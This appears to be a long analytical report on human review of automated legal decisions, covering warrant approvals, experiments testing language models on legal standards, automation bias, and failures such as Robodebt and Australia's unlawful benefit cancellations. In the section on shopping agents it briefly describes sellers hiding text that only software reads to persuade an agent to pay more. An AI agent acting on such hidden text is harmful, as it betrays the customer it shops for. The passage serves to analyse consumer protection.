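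A stronger defence of the judges is that most applications may deserve approval. Probable cause is a low threshold, officers learn what judges want, and they gain little from submitting applications that will fail. If 98 of 100 applications are sound, a judge who approves those and rejects the other two has decided every one correctly. The approval rate alone can't distinguish that judge from one who approves almost everything regardless of merit, and the researchers say they don't know what the right rate would be. Utah's agencies don't keep the text of refused applications for long, so nobody can compare them with the approved ones.

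Differences between judges are more informative. Even within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application and others fewer than 80%. If their applications were similar, some of these judges must have been too lenient or too strict. But the applications may have differed, since several officers said in interviews that they had held applications back until a more favorable judge came on duty. That would explain part of the gap, but it would also mean officers expected the choice of judge to matter.

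The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random. Most met the standard, but several had very weak grounds or asked to search too much. One officer asked for DNA samples from two people after finding a stolen gun in a car, without explaining what the DNA would show. These problems suggest that judges catch the obviously bad applications but miss some of the doubtful ones, as one might expect from a three-minute review.

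### Was volume the cause?

Officers submitted about 27 electronic applications a day in 2017 and 37 a day in 2019, and the judges on duty also handled arrest warrants, protective orders and bail. The study did not test whether caseload contributed to the three-minute reviews, but the available evidence suggests that it made little difference to how long judges took over this period.

Judges in Utah's Fourth District reviewed an average of 419 applications each during the study, compared with 112 in the rural Seventh, but the median approval in both took about two minutes and fifty seconds. Reviews also did not obviously speed up as applications increased. In the year from April 2018, judges approved more than 10,000 warrants, half of them in under three minutes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). The year before, when there were fewer warrants, nearly 60% were approved that quickly.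 The comparison is rough, but it is evidence against the view that higher volume reduced the attention judges gave each application.

Short reviews are much older than the software. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, when officers usually appeared before a judge in person, and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Judges already had conditions that encouraged quick review: they hear only from the police, often in a hurry, and seldom learn whether the search found anything. Later challenges are rare. Defendants got physical evidence excluded in 0.69% of the 7,500 criminal cases in a study of nine counties. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, the shortcomings in Utah probably exist in other states too.

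The appeal courts reviewed cases carefully but lost some of that care when their workload increased, whereas the warrant judges' review was already so brief that extra work could hardly shorten it. An authority that promises a human check on each automated decision could end up with similarly brief reviews from the start, and its records would never show a decline.

### Which outcome takes less work

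Motions that US federal trial judges leave undecided for more than six months appear on a public list. An earlier study co-written by de Figueiredo found that judges decided faster as the deadline approached and appeared to make more mistakes. Jonathan Petkun's study of the same list also found faster decisions but only mixed evidence of more mistakes, so hurrying judges does not necessarily make their decisions worse.

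Extra time seems at least to increase reviewers' effort. In *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (2020), Christoph Engel and Keren Weinshall studied Israeli courts after a reform reduced caseloads in some districts but not others, and found that judges with fewer cases put more work into each one. This fits the Second Circuit's recovery in 1998 and suggests that hiring more reviewers can restore some of the attention lost to heavy caseloads.

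Overload does not always hurt the person facing the state, however. In *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System* (2016), the economist Crystal Yang studied vacancies in US federal trial courts. She used judges' deaths and pension eligibility to isolate vacancies unrelated to local crime. Prosecutors declined more cases while seats were empty, and the defendants they did prosecute were more likely to plead guilty but less likely to go to prison. Appeal courts cannot respond to a shortage of judges by declining cases, because they must rule on every appeal.

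In each of these settings, pressure seems to favor whichever outcome takes less work. Appeal judges can uphold a ruling more quickly than they can reverse it, and prosecutors can avoid a trial by dropping a charge. In Utah, the median refusal took nearly seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval. Refusals may take longer partly because doubtful applications need more thought, but a judge who refuses one also has to give a reason, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically. By contrast, officials using the British visa tool in the previous section could refuse an application it rated red faster than they could approve it.

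Whoever designs the review can change this. In 2019, groups in Utah wanted the law to require judges to explain in writing why they approved a warrant, which would make approving a warrant more like refusing one. If an explanation added five minutes to each of 10,000 approvals a year, Utah's judges would need another 830 hours, or roughly half of one full-time post. One state could find that time for search warrants, but it would be much harder for an authority that makes millions of decisions.

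## Experiments on machines that apply legal standards and people who check them

A human check on an automated decision is worthwhile if the machine makes mistakes and the person catches them. Court records seldom show whether either happens, because nobody knows for certain what the right answer was. In an experiment, researchers can change one fact at a time, or plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds.

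### One speed limit, 52 programs

Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, studied one of the simplest legal rules, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would compare it with the limit and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to do the work. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

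Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which everyone had the same driving data, but the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Under the strictest interpretation, the driver would have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where the police stationed at most two cars.

The programmers disagreed about how much speeding to tolerate and how to count repeated readings, which police officers decide without thinking of them as legal questions. Suppose a driver does 34 mph in a 30 mph zone for three minutes and a sensor takes a reading every second. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets, while a program that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one. A program that applies the tolerance in Hatton's thresholds issues none. Some tolerance seems unavoidable, because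 the test car exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

The students had no legal training, and a real police force would presumably write a specification and test the result. But someone would still have to choose the tolerance and decide when one offence ends and the next begins. Casey and Niblett's micro-directives would require such choices for every situation on the road.

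### A war crimes appeal

Language models can read the law in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it into code first. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the appeal, a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia argued that the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required such proof, and others received one that did not. The researchers also varied whether the defendant was remorseful and working for reconciliation or unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal.

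The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Who decided | Precedent favored upholding | Precedent favored reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

The judges moved in the opposite direction from the precedent, though this may be chance in so small a group. They did respond to the defendant. When precedent favored upholding the remorseful man's conviction, most of them still reversed it, whereas GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs.

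Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows the legal materials and ignores the rest. It was more formalist than the judges, but it also upheld about three in four convictions when the precedent favored reversal, so part of its apparent adherence to precedent may be a tendency to agree with the lower court. It mentioned precedent or the earlier case in 99% of its written explanations, far more often than the judges did. The explanations are therefore poor evidence of how much the precedent affected its decisions.

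Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work, dismissed it, and upheld his conviction more often than before. Its decisions also no longer differed between the two precedents, although they had not told it to give precedent less weight. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to adjust one factor in a balancing test by editing the prompt.

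### A rule and a standard, side by side

A second paper by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tests a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute. A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court assessed damages of $750,000 for her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to mean the state where both people lived.

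They had tested 61 federal judges, who gave the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs. Posner and Saran repeated the test with seven other models:

| Who decided | Expected answer | Difference between rule and standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | better under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | better under the rule |
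| o4-mini | 79% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | better under the rule |
| Federal judges | 52% | better under the rule |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | better under the standard |

Newer models mostly did better, but GPT-4.1 did much worse than the older GPT-4o. It chose the couple's home state every time, which was right in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the top two models, but both scored 100%, so this test can't show whether their replacements are better. None of the eight models favored the more sympathetic party, and neither did the judges this time.

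The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota standard had only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and thought the couple's shared home trivial by comparison. That seems a reasonable way to apply a test about significant relationships. The Wyoming rule allows a fairer comparison. If the four versions of the Wyoming case count equally, the judges followed the rule about 77% of the time, whereas they gave the expected answer under the standard 45% of the time. GPT-5 still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

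Some of the judges' departures may also have been deliberate. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, compared with 46% under the expected answers, and they avoided it more under the standard than under the rule. Many judges dislike damage caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck this one down in 2019, after the experiment.

In the 100 South Dakota runs, GPT-5 chose the shared home state every time. The judges, given the same documents, disagreed with one another. A court system that used GPT-5 would in effect replace the "most significant relationship" standard with a "where both people live" rule, without any legislature voting for the change. Lawyers could advise their clients more cheaply, but a plaintiff whose case belonged in the other state would lose the chance to persuade a judge of that.

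### Can a model balance?

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly how models weigh law against fairness. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges on six short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with the justice of the situation, and collected about 50,000 decisions. People tended to compromise between the rule and justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little.

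A proportionality test requires the compromise that the models didn't make. If the result depends on whether a model is told to "apply the law" or "do what is just", the person who writes the prompt has already done most of the weighing. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on GPT-5 or its successors. The *Silicon Formalism* results give some reason to expect newer models to be at least as rigid when told to apply the law.

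Language models' answers to legal questions can also be unstable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose study Posner and Saran review, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide the same legal disputes repeatedly, with the randomness setting at zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions. Other researchers found that small changes in wording produced markedly different answers. GPT-5 did much better in Posner and Saran's own check, keeping its perfect score after they told it that it was in an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy. But the check used one legal problem with a fairly clear expected answer, and a model's answers are more likely to vary in a close case.

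The choice of model can matter more than the wording. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a working paper from a legal software company, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked models whether a business should break a contract when doing so would pay better than performing it. On identical facts, one model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Instructing the models to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. An agency that buys one of these models probably won't know that its answers favor a particular position on how binding a promise is.

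Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The models' instability and the differences between them support that conclusion for contested questions of interpretation. The case against using a model like GPT-5 to apply a clear rule to undisputed facts is much weaker, at least on accuracy.

### How consistent are people?

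Models should be compared with actual officials, who are often inconsistent themselves. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a *personal bond*, which requires no upfront payment, or set an amount of money to pay. Outcomes in similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of the cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

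The 55% figure probably does not describe the whole caseload. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates who refused at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The matched cases were presumably more evenly divided. Even so, a defendant's chances clearly depended on which magistrate heard the case.

Manchanda and colleagues also found that small formulas, with a handful of conditions such as age and previous warrants, could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates, not counting the cases no good formula could explain. This is a modest result, since a formula that refused everyone would be right in 82.5% of cases overall. The excluded cases made up between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these cases, every one involved a data error, a charge from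 another county, or some detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

A program trained on this database could easily be more consistent than the 21 magistrates, but it would have to decide without those details.

### When people check the machine

A person checking a program that is usually right has to notice the cases it gets wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Evidence on how common this bias is among officials is mixed.

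Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, including the last, which tested 1,345 civil servants.

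In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a negative stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, called *selective adherence*, perhaps because they were tested soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination by the tax authorities.

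This result is only partly encouraging. The participants came fresh to an unusual decision and saw a warning. The experiment cannot show whether a reviewer would still stop at a warning on the 400th file of the day, when they may have seen the program get the previous 399 right.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. In later interviews, participants said they put their companies' interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

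Someone reading one application at a time is unlikely to notice that a program prefers men, because any single recommendation can look sensible. A reviewer who sees hundreds of applications a day has enough to reveal the pattern, but only if somebody counts the outcomes. An auditor who tallies outcomes may therefore be more useful against this kind of error than another careful reader.

Automation bias was much stronger in a task that more closely resembles bulk review. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got only about 20% right and the very experienced ones about 45%, so even very experienced radiologists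 were far from a reliable check.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reading files works at all like searching images, improving a program makes its remaining errors harder to catch. At a 30% miss rate, a reviewer who sees 500 decisions a day, five of them wrong, would miss one or two errors a day, or roughly 330 in a working year of 220 days. Airport security systems show screeners fake weapons to keep them alert and measure their performance, and an authority could mix known errors into a reviewer's files in the same way.

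More time seems to help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022), people predicted students' performance with advice from a program, and those with more time were less likely to follow wrong advice. When total time was fixed, giving more of it to cases where the program was unsure, and explaining why, improved results when the program was both unsure and wrong. Using logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were useful, and that some people relied too heavily on the AI regardless of the kind of help it gave.

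A reviewer who checks the same 500 files in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. If the program marks 50 as doubtful, the reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each of the other 450 and still have more than six minutes for each doubtful one. This is probably a better use of the day, provided that the program reliably marks the files it is likely to get wrong. If it instead classified every misspelled surname as fraud with high confidence, the reviewer would spend only 20 seconds on each of those files.

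None of these experiments had an official review several hundred real files a day for months. But together they make it hard to believe that such an official would reliably catch a good program's mistakes.

### Agents that have to judge before they act

So far the machine has decided or advised, and a person or court could reconsider afterwards. An AI agent that books, buys or signs something has to determine what the law allows before it acts. A court may judge the act months later, with hindsight, by a standard such as reasonable care.

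O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers build agents for high-stakes work, such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them to act. The law would impose duties on the agents directly. Older proposals of this kind depended on translating a few laws into code, which raised the difficulties seen in the West Point experiment. O'Keefe and co-authors argue that this translation is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

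GPT-5's results support the case for AI agents that obey the law where the law is a rule. The case is also strong for the laws it emphasises, core parts of constitutional and criminal law, because an agent rarely needs to weigh anything before refusing to help with a murder. Minor rules with unwritten exceptions are harder. A self-driving car that followed the speed limit strictly would take a child who cannot breathe to hospital at 30 mph, even if a police officer would have excused it for speeding.

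Reasonable care requires an agent to predict what other people will think. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, compared models with people in more than 10,000 simulated judgements of reasonableness and found that some models reproduced the patterns behind people's answers. Like ordinary people, those models gave more weight in negligence cases to social cues than to the costs and benefits that textbooks emphasise. Describing models as strict formalists therefore seems incomplete. A model may predict a jury's reaction well and still ignore fairness when told to apply the law.

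Courts may apply a tougher standard to machines than to people, even if an agent predicts the standard for people well. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave more than 900 trial judges descriptions of accidents that differed in whether a person or a self-driving system was driving. When the system was driving, the judges assigned more liability to the vehicle and treated the same injuries as more serious. A developer who wants to avoid lawsuits would have to make an agent more cautious than a reasonable person, which would also make it less useful.

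A shopping agent takes the place of the consumer for whom the legal standard was written. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that advertising and disclosure rules all assume a person is thinking about the purchase. Courts usually ask whether a claim would mislead a reasonable or average consumer. If a seller hides text on a page that only software reads, and the text persuades an agent to pay more, no human consumer has seen a misleading claim. And an exclusion in the fine print that would mislead most people may not mislead an agent that reads every word.

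Bartholomew and Becher propose labels that show whether an agent favors particular sellers, a right for customers to move their data to a competing agent, and an off button for purchases that matter to them personally. They also call for independent auditors, which the labels would need because someone who delegates shopping to avoid reading is unlikely to read a label about the agent. The off button works only if customers know in advance which purchases they would want to make themselves.

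Suppose an AI agent finds car insurance that costs £120 a year less but excludes flood damage. Whether switching is reasonable depends on where the customer parks, how much the £120 matters to them and how much risk they like to take. The experiments suggest the agent's answer would depend heavily on its instructions and on which company made the model. If 100,000 customers use the same agent, it may make the same choice for all those who live beside a river.

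Unlike a speed camera, an agent can ask questions. It could ask about the river before it switches, and so learn the kind of fact that the Harris County database lacked. Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and customers who get 50 questions a day will soon approve requests as quickly as Utah's judges approve warrants. It would be sensible for the agent to ask mainly when a mistake is hard to undo. A customer can return running shoes bought by mistake, but can't insure a car against a flood that has already happened.

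## Automated benefit decisions: what happened in practice

Several governments have let software decide large numbers of benefit cases, and investigators later worked out what went wrong. The fullest record is of Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 on how officials designed the scheme and why they kept it going.

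### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, while employers report each worker's pay to the tax office yearly. The Department of Human Services had long used computers to compare the two sets of figures. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted on a law blog as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers then examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records, and only then might the department raise a debt.

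In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, or about 289,000 a year. Officers had been choosing 20,000 files a year to check, roughly 7% of that number. The government expected the extra reviews to save A$1.1 billion, assuming that hundreds of thousands of the mismatches were debts. But a mismatch does not always mean an overpayment, and the commission thought officers had probably already found most of the money in the files they chose. Automation therefore mostly added weaker cases.

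The online system launched fully in September 2016. Its last trial had involved about 1,000 people. After the launch, the department sent 20,000 notices every week, which was the number of cases its officers used to examine in a year.

### Income averaging

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax data often contained only a yearly total. If the person didn't supply anything better, the system divided the total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which could be the whole tax year.

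Suppose Mia earns $26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lawfully claims a benefit from January to June. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar she earns reduces it by 50 cents.

1. Mia earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. While claiming, she correctly reports no income and receives $6,500 in total.
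2. Her employer reports $26,000 for the tax year without giving exact dates. The system divides this by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
3. The system treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. That is $850 over the allowance, so it calculates that she should have received $425 less each time.
4. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of $5,525. A 10% penalty raises it to $6,077.50.

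Mia owes nothing. If her employer had entered the correct dates, the system would have put all her earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt. The result therefore depended on how carefully her employer filled in a form.

The formula could also be too lenient. Suppose Tom claims benefit from January to June while secretly earning $1,000 a fortnight, then neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. He has received $5,525 too much, but the system spreads his $13,000 in earnings over 26 fortnights and bills him for only $2,275 before the penalty. Mia would owe more than twice as much as Tom. Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefit because their income has stopped or become irregular.

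The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not comply with the legislation. The officials who prepared the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.

### Who had to prove the debt

Under Robodebt, the department no longer had to find evidence of a debt, and the person had to disprove the figure or pay it. Mia could have disproved hers with her payslips, but the notices reached back as far as five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

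Many people never responded, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. If someone didn't respond, the system averaged their income. Responding could lead to the same result. Mia might log on, see her employer's name and the figure of $26,000, and confirm both because they were correct, with no warning that the system would then average the figure. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process, and it did not explain the calculation in the debt notices.

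Asking the individual for proof can be fair. Tax authorities do it routinely, and a person with the only copy of a receipt is the obvious one to ask. But here only the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers.

*Accountability and justice*, the final report of a Senate inquiry, estimated that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age gives a higher count of 526,000 people who received debt notices.

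### Why individual appeals did not stop it

Only a small fraction of these debts reached a tribunal, and hardly any reached a court. People who couldn't tell how the department had calculated a debt had trouble challenging it, and many found it easier to pay.

From early 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in favour of people who appealed, finding that averaging alone did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its decisions at this first level, and those decisions did not bind the department in other cases. The department could accept a loss, cancel that person's debt, and go on applying the formula to everybody else. It also chose not to appeal such losses to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public.

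In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid took two women's cases to the Federal Court. The department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero before the court could rule on it. Deanna Amato's case ended that November, when the government conceded and the court declared her debt unlawful. According to the Australian Senate's history of its inquiry, the court found that income averaging was not enough to establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone the same month, more than three years after the full launch. In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

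Robodebt made the same mistake in every case where it averaged a person's income. Each successful appeal corrected only that person's debt, and it ended the case of someone who could have exposed the other errors.

### Software that never got the new discretion

Australia later had a quieter failure in which officials still looked at every case. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people must complete tasks such as job searches and appointments. Those who repeatedly fail enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure can get their payment cancelled. Anyone whose payment is cancelled loses at least four weeks' income and has to apply again.

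Until April 2022 the law was close to a rule. An official who found that a person had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, somebody missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up the same afternoon.

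The software was not changed to reflect the new discretion over cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the system cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider whether to cancel either. Cases on fettering discretion usually concern officials who follow a policy too rigidly, but these officials apparently did not know they had a choice. The law treated the computer's output as an official's decision, but this did not solve the problem, because somebody still had to exercise the discretion.

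Two teams in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had misunderstood each other. The policy team assumed the lawyers drafting the amendment knew the system cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. DEWR believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, and told Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, that nothing needed to change. Services Australia had asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion of the draft "critically important", but the Ombudsman found no evidence that it raised the matter again after a meeting four days later.

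Routine checks were unlikely to find the error because the checkers misunderstood the law in the same way. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not stop the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the employment service. By December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation 651 times, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, or close to four weeks of the basic payment.

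DEWR intended to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion properly. If its reviewers applied that test, individual consideration would have changed the result in about two-thirds of the cases. Such estimates are rare, and this one is rough because the reviewers also looked at whether each person had suffered a loss, and they were judging with hindsight in a department that had just admitted acting unlawfully.

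The Ombudsman found the remedy unfair because it again left the work to job seekers. People who disputed a refusal or had further losses, such as interest on money they had borrowed, had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when it had cancelled their payment.

A separate fault affected far more people. When a job seeker's payment is on hold, the law gives them four weeks to get back in touch before it is cancelled. In *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR acknowledges that an IT problem generally caused it to cancel these payments too early between December 2020 and December 2025. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under this power in one year. Economic Justice Australia,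 which also signed the statement, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally.

DEWR says these four-week cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. Discretionary cancellations remain on hold until early 2027 while the department arranges for people to make the decisions, according to its secretary's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026). Parliament also required a set of digital safeguards in 2022, but DEWR has only drafted them so far.

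### Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people might not have worked. If someone did not answer a questionnaire, it could find that they had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

The agency later re-examined its fraud findings up to August 2015. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings that the software had made alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped, but their involvement did not make the findings reliable. Until the review, the agency didn't know how many of its findings were correct, so it could mistake a rising total for success.

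In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, the tax authority harmed families even when it was right that a payment or receipt was missing. The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority demanded back the entire year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 could owe all €10,000.

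Software helped select families for checks, but officials enforced the repayments, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld their all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 the court reversed itself, holding that the authority could reduce a demand in proportion to what was missing. By then the demands had ruined thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The families needed a proportionality test and somebody willing to apply it, and having a person review each file would have achieved little while officials and judges believed the law left them no choice.

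### Canada automates only approvals

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by complexity, including those from tourists and visiting relatives. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's own impact assessment of the system and an outside technical review. The software can decide that an applicant meets the eligibility conditions, but only officers can refuse an application. Officers also screen the applications that the software finds eligible, and can reconsider eligibility if something looks wrong.

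Officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis of an application. This should reduce automation bias, since they can't defer to a score they haven't seen. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a decision tree, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions.

This design avoids the worst feature of Robodebt. If Australia had adopted it, software could have closed harmless mismatches, but an officer would have had to raise every debt. The number of people the government could wrongly pursue would have depended on the number of officers. Automatic approvals also produce few complaints, and officers could spend the time saved on difficult files, unless the department cuts staff instead.

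However, the design makes some effects harder to see:

- **Wrong approvals.** Applicants who get a visa by mistake won't appeal, so the department learns about these errors only if it looks for them.
- **Unequal waiting.** An applicant whom the software could have approved quickly, but didn't, has received no refusal to challenge.
- **A changed pile.** Suppose officers would refuse 20 of every 100 applications, and the software approves 50 of the others. The officers now refuse 20 out of 50. An officer who knows that the easy approvals have gone may read the remaining files with more suspicion.

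The study has no evidence that officers have become more suspicious, but the impact assessment gives outsiders little to check. It does not explain which features of an application the system uses or how sorting affects the final results. The department has not published much of its documentation on bias testing, and it rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the system only approves applications.

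Das and colleagues also read discussions on Reddit, where applicants tried to work out how the department decides. One poster described a friend whom an officer had refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. A person wrote the letter he received, but it was hardly more informative than a Robodebt notice. Another poster was due to give birth in November and needed her parents' help, but did not know whether to apply again after a refusal. These posts are good evidence that applicants don't understand the decisions, but they can't show that the sorting system caused a refusal or a delay, because applicants don't know how it treated their files.

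### What fewer cases would have changed

Four causes recur in these systems, and reducing the number of cases would not have helped equally with all of them.

| Cause | Clearest example | Likely effect of fewer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | Income averaging; full repayment in the Netherlands | Fewer victims, but the same result for each |
| Missing discretion | Australia's 985 cancellations | Almost none |
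| Reversed burden | Robodebt's online process | More chance for officers to get the evidence themselves |
| Sheer volume | 20,000 notices a week | Shorter queues and time to investigate complaints |

If the department had kept averaging but sent only 20,000 notices a year, it would have reached about 80,000 people in four years instead of more than 400,000. But if Mia had been one of them, her bill would still have been $6,077.50.

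Volume mattered more through its effect on the burden of proof. Under the old process, an officer could obtain payslips and correct bad figures. The department didn't have enough staff to do that for 20,000 new cases a week, which would have required about 650 full-time officers at an hour per case. The scheme's expected savings also depended on keeping people away from staff. In this sense, the volume led the department to reverse the burden of proof, which allowed the formula to go uncorrected.

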